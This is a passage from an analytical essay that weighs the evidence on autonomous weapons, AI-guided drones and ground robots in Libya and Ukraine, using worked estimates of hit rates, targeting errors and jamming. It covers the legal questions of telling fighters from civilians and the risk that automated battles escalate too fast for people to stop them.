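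Recognition software can run much faster than that. Swift's gate detector processed an image in 40 milliseconds, but it only had to find gates. People behind a hedge, in shadow or half hidden by a wall are harder to recognize, and a machine may have to wait for a better view, just as a person does. Taking hundreds of pictures a second doesn't help much if they all show the same misleading view, such as a coat on a post that looks like a person. A higher frame rate would not have helped the camera that missed Marines under a cardboard box.

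A robot that fires before it has clearly identified the people it sees will attack more of the wrong ones. Suppose it sees 10 fighters and 90 civilians. If it fires at once and classifies 90 percent of each group correctly, it attacks 9 fighters and 9 civilians, so half of its attacks are mistakes. If watching for another second or two raises its accuracy to 99 percent, about 8 percent of its attacks are mistakes. These accuracies are invented, but the pattern holds whenever fighters are a small minority of the people in view.

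Someone who wants to surrender needs a second or two to drop a rifle and raise his hands, however fast the robot facing him can react. A robot that fires 50 milliseconds after seeing a rifle will kill people who were about to surrender, and soldiers who learn this will have less reason to stop fighting.

A robot force indifferent to civilians could accept these mistakes. It would still waste ammunition on decoys and give away its position by firing at them, and it would need a reliable way to avoid shooting its own machines.

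Fast reactions are most useful once the target has been identified, as in terminal guidance, where a person has already chosen it, or when returning fire at a muzzle flash. But much of the killing in Ukraine begins when a drone finds a man who may never see it, and artillery fires three to five minutes later. Reacting a fifth of a second faster would shorten that delay by about 0.1 percent. Faster information sharing, which cut the delay from 20 minutes, saved thousands of times as much time.

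### Battles too fast to stop

Scharre's main worry about speed is that people could lose the ability to stop a war. He expects that automatic defence could spread over several decades from a few ships and batteries to a whole front, with thousands of drones on each side responding to one another. Human commanders would be like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general plan but too slow to intervene in each exchange.

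Scharre compares the danger of autonomous weapons reacting faster than people to a stock market flash crash. In May 2010 American share prices fell by about 9 percent and recovered most of the loss within little more than half an hour, as trading programs reacted to one another. Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too violently. Scharre warns of a "flash war", in which two sides' weapons could turn a small incident into a large battle before anyone understood what had happened, with no circuit breaker to halt the fighting. An exchange can also cancel trades afterwards, which is impossible with a missile strike.

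Rodriguez objected that defence officials don't want to take people out of the loop, so it isn't obvious why they would. Scharre agreed that American officers want to keep humans in control, but he thinks whether they do will ultimately depend on what works on the battlefield. If one side's machines make worse decisions but faster, the other side may feel forced to follow.

Physical delays weaken the comparison with markets. A share order crosses a network in milliseconds, while a drone flying at 20 metres a second needs more than eight minutes to cover 10 kilometres. Batteries run down and launchers need reloading, so a physical battle has pauses in which people could intervene, unless they have automated the decision to launch the next wave. Scharre expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption of AI in cyberwarfare, which has no such logistical delays.

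A state can also limit its own weapons without the enemy's agreement, for example by programming them to stop after a set time or number of shots until a person authorises more. This would prevent its side from escalating indefinitely, but an enemy who discovered the limit could attack during the pause. Such limits are therefore easier to adopt for an isolated border incident than in the middle of a war, when each side has most to fear from stopping first.

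## Hitting the target and choosing it: drones with AI guidance

In Ukraine, software already steers many attack drones over the last few hundred metres, and by some accounts it hits the target far more often than a pilot does. In nearly every case, a person has chosen the target first. A high hit rate is therefore good evidence that a machine can hit a target it is given, but weak evidence that it can choose one.

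### How terminal guidance works

The pilot of a drone with terminal guidance flies it to the area by video, finds a target on the screen and switches on the software, usually 100 to 1,000 metres from the target. One program then tracks the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone, as CSIS describes for a module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. With another Ukrainian system, the VGI-9, the pilot can still make small corrections while the link to the drone lasts, but the drone carries on without them.

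Pilots often lose control in this last stretch. A drone that descends behind a hill or a row of houses loses radio contact. Jammers that protect valuable equipment cut the link within roughly 200 to 300 metres, and a drone flying at 25 metres a second takes 8 to 12 seconds to cross that distance with nobody steering it. CSIS also heard of signal delays of two to three seconds, in which time a truck at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

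Satellite links can also fail. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that steep dives sometimes break the Starlink connection of the Hornet, a medium-range attack drone, but that the drone can then finish the attack by itself. McAuliffe reports in *Lethal algorithms* that in November 2025 a Ukrainian FPV drone hit a Russian tank that a person had selected, after the drone's link had failed.

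### What the hit rates mean

CSIS's figures, published in March 2025, are striking. Guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent, and crews often needed only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. If each drone hits with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n drones hits is

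P(at least one hit) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table gives the number of drones needed for a 90 percent chance of at least one hit, and the average number a crew would use if it sent them one at a time and stopped after the first hit.

| Hit rate | Drones for a 90% chance | Average until the first hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 10 |
| 15% (middle of CSIS's range by hand) | 15 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 11 | 5 |
| 30% | 7 | 3.3 |
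| 40% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 75% (middle of CSIS's range with guidance) | 2 | 1.3 |

CSIS's "eight or nine" is probably an average, since it fits the right-hand column better than the middle one and matches a hit rate of about 12 percent. At that rate, about a third of targets would take more than nine drones. The reduction also depends on how skilled the pilots were before they had guidance. CSIS was told that highly skilled pilots hit 30 to 50 percent of the time, and for them guidance cuts the number of drones needed for a 90 percent chance of a hit from about five to two.

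These figures come from interviews with officers and manufacturers, not from a trial that sent guided and unguided drones against the same targets. Some of the people interviewed sell the software. CSIS also says guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, but the increase it reports, from 15 to 75 percent, is fivefold.

A "hit" is also a fairly loose standard. Ukrainian forces expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit the tank or trench, but not necessarily at the point the pilot would have chosen. The maker of the ZIR module claims a precision of about 90 centimetres. An error of that size hardly matters against a trench, but a drone can hit a tank without disabling it. If only half of the hits disabled the target, 5 guided drones or 30 unguided ones would be needed for a 90 percent chance of disabling it.

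Three months later, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) gave a much less favourable account, reporting that neither army was using AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw". It normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, he said, but crews struggled to get quadcopters within range of a target. The drones also had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras couldn't recognise a target 500 metres away. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 drone lock on to an armoured vehicle, turn away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

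The Institute's report gives no hit rates, so it doesn't directly contradict the 70 to 80 percent figure, and both accounts could be right. Suppose crews launch 100 drones, 40 get close enough to lock on and 30 of those hit. The hit rate is 75 percent per lock but 30 percent per launch. For a 90 percent chance of at least one hit, crews would have to launch seven drones, rather than the two that the 75 percent rate implies. A manufacturer has good reason to quote the rate per lock, but a commander with a limited stock of drones needs the rate per launch.

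Independent figures suggest that unguided drones may do better than CSIS's interviewees said. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, so 20 to 40 percent arrived. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served in an FPV team in Ukraine, wrote in War on the Rocks in June 2025 that 43 percent of his team's sorties hit the intended target. The rate fell to between 20 and 30 percent when he included missions the team had to decline because of weather, faults or jamming. Pilots flew most of these drones by hand, so these figures can be used to check CSIS's lower range but not its higher one.

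Guidance would be worth buying even if it performed less well than CSIS's interviewees claim. The Fourth Law's module costs $50 to $100. Even at $100, it adds only a fifth to the price of a $500 drone, so it pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by a fifth, from 15 to 18 percent.

AI guidance spread from a very low base. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million it contracted that year. Zhluktenko told Business Insider in August 2026 that many Ukrainian drones could now lock on to a target. McAuliffe, writing the following month, found no reliable totals but said reports suggested that drones with such features were still a small share of the millions both sides had used.

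### Why choosing is harder than hitting

Once a pilot has marked a truck, the software only has to track it for perhaps half a minute. A drone that searches for its own targets has to classify every object it flies over, and each one adds a chance of error.

Suppose a drone searches an area with two tanks and 2,000 other things that might be mistaken for one, such as sheds, tractors and wrecks. Its software recognises 90 percent of tanks and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else, so it will flag about 22 objects, fewer than two of them tanks. If the drone attacks the first thing it flags, it has about an 8 percent chance of picking a tank, and with a 75 percent hit rate, about a 6 percent chance of hitting one. It would take more than 35 such drones to have a 90 percent chance of hitting a tank. Perfect aim would reduce that number only to 27, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1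 percent would reduce it to six.

People can make the problem easier by narrowing the area the drone searches. The drone still selects the target, but the people who set the area have already done much of the selecting. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports a successful Swedish test in which the drone relied on a map that people had drawn. If the map cuts the number of other objects in the area from 2,000 to 20, the software in the example will usually flag only the tanks.

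Some weapons have been able to choose their own targets for decades because those targets are easy to distinguish. Israel's Harpy, developed in the 1980s, can circle for up to nine hours and dives onto any air defence radar it detects. Few other things transmit similar signals. Under a loose enough definition, even a land mine selects its target. Using a camera to choose targets by their appearance is newer and harder.

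### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The first widely reported claim that a camera-guided drone had hunted people by itself came from a panel of UN experts monitoring the war in Libya. In March 2020, Turkish-equipped forces loyal to the government in Tripoli began to drive back the troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel reported a year later that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the retreating troops and their convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target. The panel said the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

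*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reprints the passage and an article from The Verge that examines it. The panel didn't say outright that an autonomous drone had killed anyone. It also left unclear whether the drones' links were off during the attacks, since a weapon that can work without a link may still have one. Missiles and howitzers were firing in the same battle, so it is hard to attribute any particular death to Kargu-2. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) likewise treats the episode as a possible use of autonomous weapons.

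The panel's sources were also limited. The French military site Theatrum Belli points out that the war and the pandemic had forced the investigators to work mostly remotely, using testimony and social media. Without intercepts of the drones' radio traffic, it is difficult to see how they could have known that no operator was involved.

Turkish officials and the manufacturer denied the claim, as they had an obvious interest in doing. Military sources told Al-Monitor (2021) that the drones had flown themselves to the target area, where operators on the ground decided on each strike. The EurAsian Times reported that the chief executive of STM, which makes the Kargu-2, said an operator has to press a button. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish defence official İsmail Demir also denied the claim but acknowledged that the capability was technically possible.

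In both accounts, people launched the drones against a force they had already identified as the enemy. The dispute is over whether a person or the drone chose the individual truck or soldier. An onlooker couldn't have told, because a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same whether it is working autonomously or under manual control, according to Zachary Kallenborn, a weapons analyst quoted by The Verge. Finding out would require examining the drone, its software or its records.

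### Swarms and "Terminator mode" in Ukraine

The physical evidence from Ukraine is better because investigators can examine Russian drones that fail to explode. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert described Russian drones flying in groups of two to six, with different-coloured wings so they could recognise one another. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day. The drones navigated by the terrain, classified what they saw and selected targets without an operator's approval.

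The description matches the V2U, a drone that Russia has used in combat since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. McAuliffe says that versions from late 2025 had no external communications hardware. That is strong evidence that nobody steered them after launch, but weaker evidence about how they found their targets, because a drone flying to stored coordinates doesn't need that hardware either. People still chose where to send the drones and which kinds of object the software would look for. No published hit rate shows how often the software picked the right targets.

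In the stricter sense, a group of drones is a swarm when its members share information and divide up the work. If six drones each pick one of six vehicles at random, they will attack only about four different vehicles on average, because some will choose the same one, while a group that coordinates can attack all six. In March 2025 CSIS said that drones able to communicate, decide and adapt together were not yet fully developed, and that experiments were small.

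Later that year Ukraine reportedly used a simple version in combat. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how*, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes three drones that flew towards a Russian position at night and decided among themselves when to strike. People had apparently chosen the position, so the drones mainly decided the timing. Ukraine also announced a "mother drone" that could carry two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres and find targets by itself, but the Institute for the Study of War considered it unclear how autonomous or effective the drone really was.

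The boldest Ukrainian claim is about a test in mid-2024 that became public only in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications, searched for targets and attacked in what he called "Terminator mode". According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. People chose the area, launched the drones and left the decision to attack to them.

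There was apparently no video of the attacks. *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the developers concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. The developers may have been right, but soldiers were dying near Chasiv Yar from many other causes. McAuliffe also notes reports that the drones were pre-programmed. If so, they may not have selected targets at all.

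Ukraine's own rules are unclear. Small Wars Journal says the country prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack, but that is the stage where its forces use terminal guidance. Tom's Hardware describes the rule as a ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, which makes more sense. Officials were already discussing with manufacturers whether to loosen it.

### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

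The best-documented case so far is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that people programmed a small winged drone, a Molniya, to fly to a particular gas station. Ukrainian investigators say that close to the station, the software chose the exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks. But the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men.

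Several pieces of evidence suggest that no pilot was involved. The drone was one of about six, and air defence officials detected no radio signals from any of them. Drones recovered in the city had cameras but no antennas for a link to an operator. They carried small commercial Nvidia computers with unencrypted contents, so investigators could read the stored images of the terrain and the types of object that the software was trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed the computer model from The New York Times' photographs.

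Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's investigation, points out that Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones from the attack, but that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. The interpretation of the code also comes from Ukrainian officials, who are not neutral. The hardware is well established, but outsiders have had less opportunity to check what the software did on that flight.

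Even if the Ukrainian account is correct, the drone may not meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. People had selected one gas station, and the software chose which part of it to hit. The software selected a target if each propane tank counts as a separate one, but only an aim point if the target was the whole station. McAuliffe calls this "partial autonomy", while the headline on Kramer's article says AI guided the drone entirely.

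The three deaths are therefore poor evidence that a machine can pick out people to kill. The drone was looking for propane tanks, and it killed bystanders because it couldn't fly over a building. There is also no sign that the software misidentified anything. It may have been able to recognise a propane tank, but the people who planned the test had sent it to a civilian gas station.

Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been removed as defence minister, said Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Meduza found no reports of deaths from those attacks, and McAuliffe says the system is not in mass production. In Zaporizhzhia, people have put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

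### Vehicles, people and the duty to spare

An autonomous weapon attacks whatever matches its "target profile", the ICRC's term for a generalised description of a type of target. A profile works reasonably well for tanks, because they are military by nature and few other things look like them. If the drone attacks a wrecked tank, it wastes its explosive but may harm nobody. Profiles work less well for trucks and cars, because armies and civilians drive the same models.

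People are the hardest targets to choose correctly, because the law depends on what they are doing as well as who they are. Enemy soldiers are generally lawful targets even when they aren't fighting, but the law protects them once they surrender, fall into enemy hands, or are too badly wounded to defend themselves. They still wear the same uniform, so software trained on pictures of soldiers can recognise a soldier correctly and still attack someone the law protects.

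Kallenborn compared camera-guided drones with older weapons that target radar. A child walking down the street doesn't carry a powerful radar, he said, but AI might mistake the child for a soldier. He cited research in which changing a single pixel made image recognition software give a completely different answer. He considered it an open question how often such errors happen in war, and no error rate is given for any of the cases in Libya or Ukraine.

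The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian property, to call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. Small Wars Journal argues that these duties require human judgement, and that responsibility becomes hard to trace when software chooses the target. The developer, the manufacturer, the commander and the state could each blame another, and a drone with no communications link may leave no video or operator's log to settle the dispute.

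Terminal guidance creates a smaller version of the same problem, even though a person picks the target. A drone flying at 25 metres a second takes 20 seconds to cover the last 500 metres and 40 seconds to cover the last 1,000. That is long enough for a soldier to surrender or for a child to walk up to the targeted truck. A pilot may be able to steer the drone away, but only if the link still works, and the software is meant for situations where jamming has cut it.

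Some experts think autonomous weapons could make war less harmful. A drone with a camera might turn away from a school bus, whereas an artillery shell can't detect what it is about to hit. Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, noted in 2013 that supporters of such weapons wanted to judge them against human soldiers, whose conduct "is not always a very high standard". If machines made fewer mistakes, there might even be a duty to use them. The argument is serious, but it depends on comparing the error rates of machines and soldiers, which nobody has yet been able to do for the drones in Ukraine.

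In 2021, the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest, for example by allowing their use only against military objects and away from civilians. It said at the time that armies mostly used such weapons this way already. UN talks have so far produced no binding rules, and the states will meet again in November 2026 to review the treaty under which the talks are held.

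A robot force indifferent to all of this would have a much easier task. Its software would only need to recognise people, not tell fighters from civilians, and it could ignore raised hands. But indiscriminate attacks take many more drones. In a village with 50 fighters and 950 civilians, a force with a 75 percent hit rate would need about 67 drones to hit all the fighters if it could identify them, and about 1,330 if it couldn't and had to hit everyone.

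## Attacking and holding positions with robots alone: Ukraine, 2024 to 2026

Since late 2024, Ukrainian units have reported several attacks in which machines did all the fighting. Nearly all the evidence comes from the Ukrainian side. People steered the machines, so the attacks are mainly a test of the hardware.

### Lyptsi, December 2024

The first claim came from a spokesperson for Khartiia, a National Guard brigade, who announced a ground attack near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, that used only ground robots and FPV drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* relayed the announcement. The spokesperson did not identify the positions or give the date, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine military deploys dozens of ground robots, UAVs, FPV drones* put the attack at the beginning of December.

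The Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025) gives the most detailed account, based on interviews with officers. The brigade's commander asked for the attack within a week, and the units rehearsed it three times. About 30 machines took part, including ground robots with explosives or machine guns, FPV drones and larger drones that dropped munitions. Each machine had its own pilot. Counting planners and support staff, fewer than 100 people ran the operation, or roughly three per machine. The attack lasted an hour or two.

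The brigade said Russian mortars and drones fired on the robots but destroyed none. Mud caused more trouble. A sergeant said in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Conducts the First-Ever Assault Done Exclusively with Drones* that one robot carrying explosives got stuck on its way to the target and a machine-gun robot on its way back. Reaching the target was therefore the weakest step in the engagement chain, but enough robots got through to destroy several shelters. Surprise probably helped a lot, since few Russian soldiers had faced ground robots before.

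Infantry moved in to occupy the position as soon as the robots had finished, and Ukrainian troops still held it when the article appeared in February 2025.

### The surrender of 2025 and Zelensky's "first"

On 9 July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade claimed that its machines had captured a position and taken prisoners. Neighbouring units had attacked the position twice and failed, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*.

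In the video, according to the Deccan Herald, several small robots, each carrying 30 kilograms of explosives, drove towards a trench in the Kharkiv region. An aerial drone dropped a bomb, then one robot rushed in and exploded while the others waited. The soldiers in the trench then held up a sheet of cardboard with a message that they wanted to surrender. Two men came out, and aerial drones guided them to the Ukrainian lines.

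Every step of the chain succeeded, and the threat of a second explosion was enough to end the fight. But people read the sign, believed it and held the other robots back. Infantry entered once the Russians had surrendered, according to Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*.

A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) gave a different account, with 17 prisoners, a robot that fired a rocket and a broadcast demand to surrender. It may describe another attack or misreport this one. The deputy commander of NC13, the brigade's ground robot unit, told Reuters that at least two prisoners had surrendered to its robots, in a report The Jerusalem Post published as *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*. The lower number is more likely for the attack in the video, because the commander would probably not have said "at least two" if the robots had taken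 17.

In April 2026 President Zelensky announced that unmanned machines alone had taken an enemy position "for the first time in the history of this war". He gave no date, location or scale. In The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026), a Ukrainian analyst guessed that the position was small and secondary, and the newspaper's experts thought the statement was mainly public relations. The Deccan Herald links the claim to the surrender of 2025, while 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* links it to Khartiia's earlier operation. If either is right, the capture took place between nine and sixteen months before the announcement. Because the claim may refer to one of these earlier operations, it shouldn't count as an additional capture.

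Robots have also destroyed positions that nobody tried to capture. In February 2026 Russian troops in a school in Kupiansk hung nets over the windows, which stopped aerial drones from getting in. Khartiia sent ground robots instead, one of them carrying more than 225 kilograms of explosives. The explosion brought down the building with at least nine soldiers inside, the officer who planned the attack told the Deccan Herald. The robots' drivers were in a city far from the front.

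*Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes a smaller fight north of Dobropillia, where two machine-gun robots and three aerial drones killed five Russian infiltrators hiding in buildings. Operators controlled all five machines. The fight supports the least ambitious claim about robots, that a few can beat a few soldiers, at least when people identify the targets.

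### Operation Vivaldi

The biggest test of robots in an offensive was Operation Vivaldi, in which Ukraine's Third Army Corps pushed Russian forces back near Lyman, in the north of the Donetsk region. The operation began in March according to *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power* (Axe, 2026), but in May according to *Ucrania dice haber recuperado 176 kilómetros cuadrados de territorio* (ABC Color, 2026). The corps announced its end on 14 October.

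The corps's commander, Andrii Biletskyi, claimed 277 square kilometres of recaptured land, according to Censor.NET's *Third Army Corps completes Operation "Vivaldi"*. UA.News' *Ukraine Reclaimed Another 101 km² of Territory During Operation Vivaldi* attributes 101 of those to the last phase alone. Axe gives only about 34 square miles (88 square kilometres), but he may have used an early figure, since the corps reported 85 square kilometres in mid-September. Any total also depends on whose map it starts from, because the two armies' positions were intermixed. Biletskyi said Russia had claimed 1,260 square kilometres in the area but never held most of it.

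In the offensive, some robots fired grenade launchers at Russian positions, then drove in and exploded. The corps says the defenders mistook them for an infantry assault group. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reports that their operators were tens of kilometres away. The corps also filled old Soviet BTR-60 armoured personnel carriers with explosives and steered them into the strongest fortifications, according to Censor.NET's *Operation 'Vivaldi'*. Other robots cleared mines.

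Heavy drones carried some of the robots more than 10 kilometres behind the Russian lines. Flying shortens the most dangerous part of the journey, because a drone at 50 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 12 minutes, while a ground robot at 6 kilometres an hour takes 100. The Russians found and destroyed the first two robots the corps delivered this way. A second pair, sent the same day, reached and destroyed a shelter where Russian troops gathered, according to LB.ua's *Третій армійський корпус показав перше у світі десантування НРК у тил противника* (2026).

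NC13's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, put the success rate of these missions at about 80 percent, but he didn't say how many there had been or what counted as success. If there had been only ten missions and eight succeeded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 45 to 97 percent. RealClearDefense's *Can Robots Bring Maneuver Warfare Back?* (2026) says a robot delivered behind the lines in August continued its mission "independently", which probably means without the drone that carried it rather than without an operator.

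The operation relied heavily on human soldiers. At least four brigades took part, along with artillery, aircraft and electronic warfare units. Biletskyi said the machines disrupted the defences before the infantry advanced. He put Russian losses at more than 8,000 killed and wounded and Ukrainian losses at a seventh of that, which implies more than 1,100 Ukrainian casualties. The robots also completed about 15,700 missions and delivered about 3,300 tons of cargo, according to RealClearDefense. That averages 210 kilograms per mission, so much of their work was probably carrying supplies.

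Vivaldi is good evidence that robots can help an army take ground from a larger force, but much weaker evidence that they could have done it alone, because nobody can separate their contribution from that of the guns, drones and soldiers around them.

### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

In early November 2026 Russian channels published video of what may have been the largest robot attack of the war. According to the Russian account in Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026), 28 ground robots from Ukraine's Third Army Corps advanced on Russian positions near Lyman. Eighteen carried disposable grenade launchers, two carried automatic ones, and eight carried only explosives. Russian reconnaissance spotted them, and FPV drones and drones dropping munitions stopped the attack.

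One Ukrainian website, relying on Russian material, dated the attack to 28 October. In a second article on the same footage, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026), Axe dates the attack to 30 October or shortly before, and places it near the village of Druzheliubivka in the Kharkiv region rather than in Donetsk. He calls it the largest confirmed attack of its kind, but Ukraine had not confirmed it by 6 November. The Ukrainian magazine Focus, in *Без жодного піхотинця* (2026), also found no confirmation. The video shows drones hitting robots, but not whether any robot got close enough to fire. Pro-Russian sources claim that the defenders destroyed all 28.

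If the Russian account is right, the attack failed as the robots approached the target. At 6 kilometres an hour, they would have needed 50 minutes to cross 5 kilometres of open ground, which would have given drone crews plenty of time to respond.

It would also be an example of robots failing together, because a reconnaissance drone that spots one robot in a group will probably spot the rest. If each robot had instead had an independent 20 percent chance of getting through, the chance of all 28 failing would have been only about 1 in 500. Sada El-Balad's *أوكرانيا تهاجم الخطوط الروسية بـ28 روبوتا أرضيا في أكبر اشتباك موثق* quotes Russian sources as saying that the robots had no air cover. Aerial drones had supported the attacks at Lyptsi and in 2025, so the mistake may have been to send ground robots without them.

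Axe argues that the defeat may not matter much because the robots are cheap and the next 28 might get through. Some models cost a few tens of thousands of dollars. At $20,000 each, 28 robots would cost $560,000. If the defenders used five $500 drones on each robot, they stopped the attack for $70,000, an eighth of what the robots cost. Losing the robots still hurt Ukraine less than losing a company of infantry would have, because it is short of tens of thousands of trained infantrymen.

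### How often robots attack

Ukraine uses ground robots heavily, but rarely to attack. The defence ministry's monthly counts, reproduced in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, rose from 7,511 missions in January 2026 to 25,143 in August, doubling about every four months. The first three months total 24,543, which fits Zelensky's claim in April of more than 22,000 missions in a quarter.

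The ministry counted 9,072 robot missions of all kinds in March. UNITED24 Media says that most missions delivered supplies or evacuated the wounded, and puts the number of assault missions so far only in the dozens. The Deccan Herald was therefore almost certainly mistaken when it reported that robots with explosives, machine guns or other weapons carried out more than 9,000 missions that month.

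The ministry also said in June that robots had completed more than 50,000 supply and evacuation missions since January. The total for all missions up to the end of May was 49,630, so armed missions can only have been a small share. Even 100 assaults would be less than 0.1 percent of the 111,377 missions between January and August. The figure of "dozens" may leave out some fighting, though, since NC13's deputy commander told Reuters that his unit runs operations virtually every day.

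Production is growing too. According to Axe, the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine would receive 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026. In September, Noone put the number in service at several thousand. Both figures could be right if the army loses or wears out robots almost as fast as it receives them. Alternatively, deliveries may have fallen short of 25,000.

### American exercises

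The US Army has tested robots against infantry in exercises, where it can repeat a battle and change one thing at a time. In 2019 its Maneuver Battle Lab at Fort Benning ran nearly a dozen computer-simulated battles, which Sydney Freedberg described in Breaking Defense. A platoon of about 40 soldiers, reinforced with drones and ground robots, attacked a defending company of about 120. The captain who commanded the platoon said it accomplished its mission with almost no risk to its soldiers. The same platoon did badly when it fought without the robots.

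Armies traditionally want three attackers for every defender, but the simulation had one attacker for every three defenders. That is a ninefold difference, close to the tenfold increase in combat power that the article reported. However, simulated robots get stuck in mud or lose their radio links only if the designers include those failures. The simulated defenders also apparently had no comparable robots or drones, whereas Russian drones reportedly stopped the attack near Lyman.

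In March 2024, Army soldiers at Fort Irwin in California sent real robots ahead of them into a mock town. This was a demonstration, so it didn't measure how often the robots would have won. Because soldiers fought alongside the robots in both exercises, the evidence is about how much robots help infantry, which Vivaldi also tested.

### Control links and jamming

An operator has to send commands to a robot and receive video from it. An ordinary radio link needs a fairly clear path between the two antennas. Over smooth ground, its maximum range is roughly the sum of the two antennas' distances to the horizon. A robot with an antenna 1 metre up can reach a 10-metre mast about 15 kilometres away, or a relay drone at 100 metres about 39 kilometres away. Hills, trees and buildings shorten these ranges. Operators therefore use relays, but each relay is another machine that can fail or be attacked.

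Jamming works by drowning out the signal. If both transmitters send in all directions, the ratio of jamming to signal at the robot's receiver is

J/S = (P_j / P_s) × (d_s / d_j)²

where P_j and P_s are the power of the jammer and of the operator's transmitter, and d_j and d_s are their distances from the robot. If the operator is 10 kilometres away and an equally powerful jammer is 1 kilometre away, the jamming is 100 times stronger than the command signal. The ratio gets worse as the robot approaches the enemy, which is when it most needs instructions. The video travels the other way, to a receiver further from the jammer, so an operator may be able to watch a robot that no longer obeys.

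Satellite links avoid much of this. The antenna points at the sky, so it picks up less interference from a jammer on the ground. Starlink also switches rapidly between frequencies. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute told Noone that this made operations like the one near Dobropillia possible, although Starlink is "not impervious" to jamming. Russia is working with China on cheaper ways to block it.

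But Ukraine doesn't own the satellites. On the night of 14 October 2026, SpaceX's Starshield terminals, which run on a military package, began losing connection at speeds above about 160 kilometres an hour. Interfax-Ukraine's *Starlink restrictions complicate work of interceptors, Defense Ministry in contact with US* cites ministry sources who said SpaceX had imposed the limit without warning. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, denied responsibility, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026). By 24 October the terminals were working at more than 400 kilometres an hour again.

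Ground robots drive far below those speeds, so the limit shouldn't have cut them off directly, but the ministry's sources said it reduced front-line supply and signal relaying. A complete shutdown would be far worse. The front has tens of thousands of terminals, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026), a Greek newspaper's version of a Ukrainian article. Starlink had already blocked Russian forces from using the system in February. A robot force that depended on satellites would therefore need its own satellites, or a supplier that nobody could persuade to switch off the service.

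A robot can carry only a few kilometres of jam-proof fibre-optic cable, which Axe says often catches on trees and rocks and breaks. Ukrainian units have responded by fitting several kinds of communication link to each robot. If three links each failed independently 20 percent of the time, all three would fail at once less than 1 percent of the time, but one explosion or a flat battery can disable them all.

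Software that could drive and fight without a link would remove the problem and the need for most of the pilots. Zinkevych doubts that such software belongs on the battlefield. In *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, a CNN report by Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, he asked how anyone could be sure that it would tell friend from foe, and said a human must always make the final decision.

### Holding a position for 45 days

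The strongest evidence that a robot can hold ground is a claim the Third Army Corps made in late 2025, reported by Kottasová and colleagues. The corps said that one robot with a machine gun had held off a Russian advance for 45 days, with only light maintenance and a recharge every two days.

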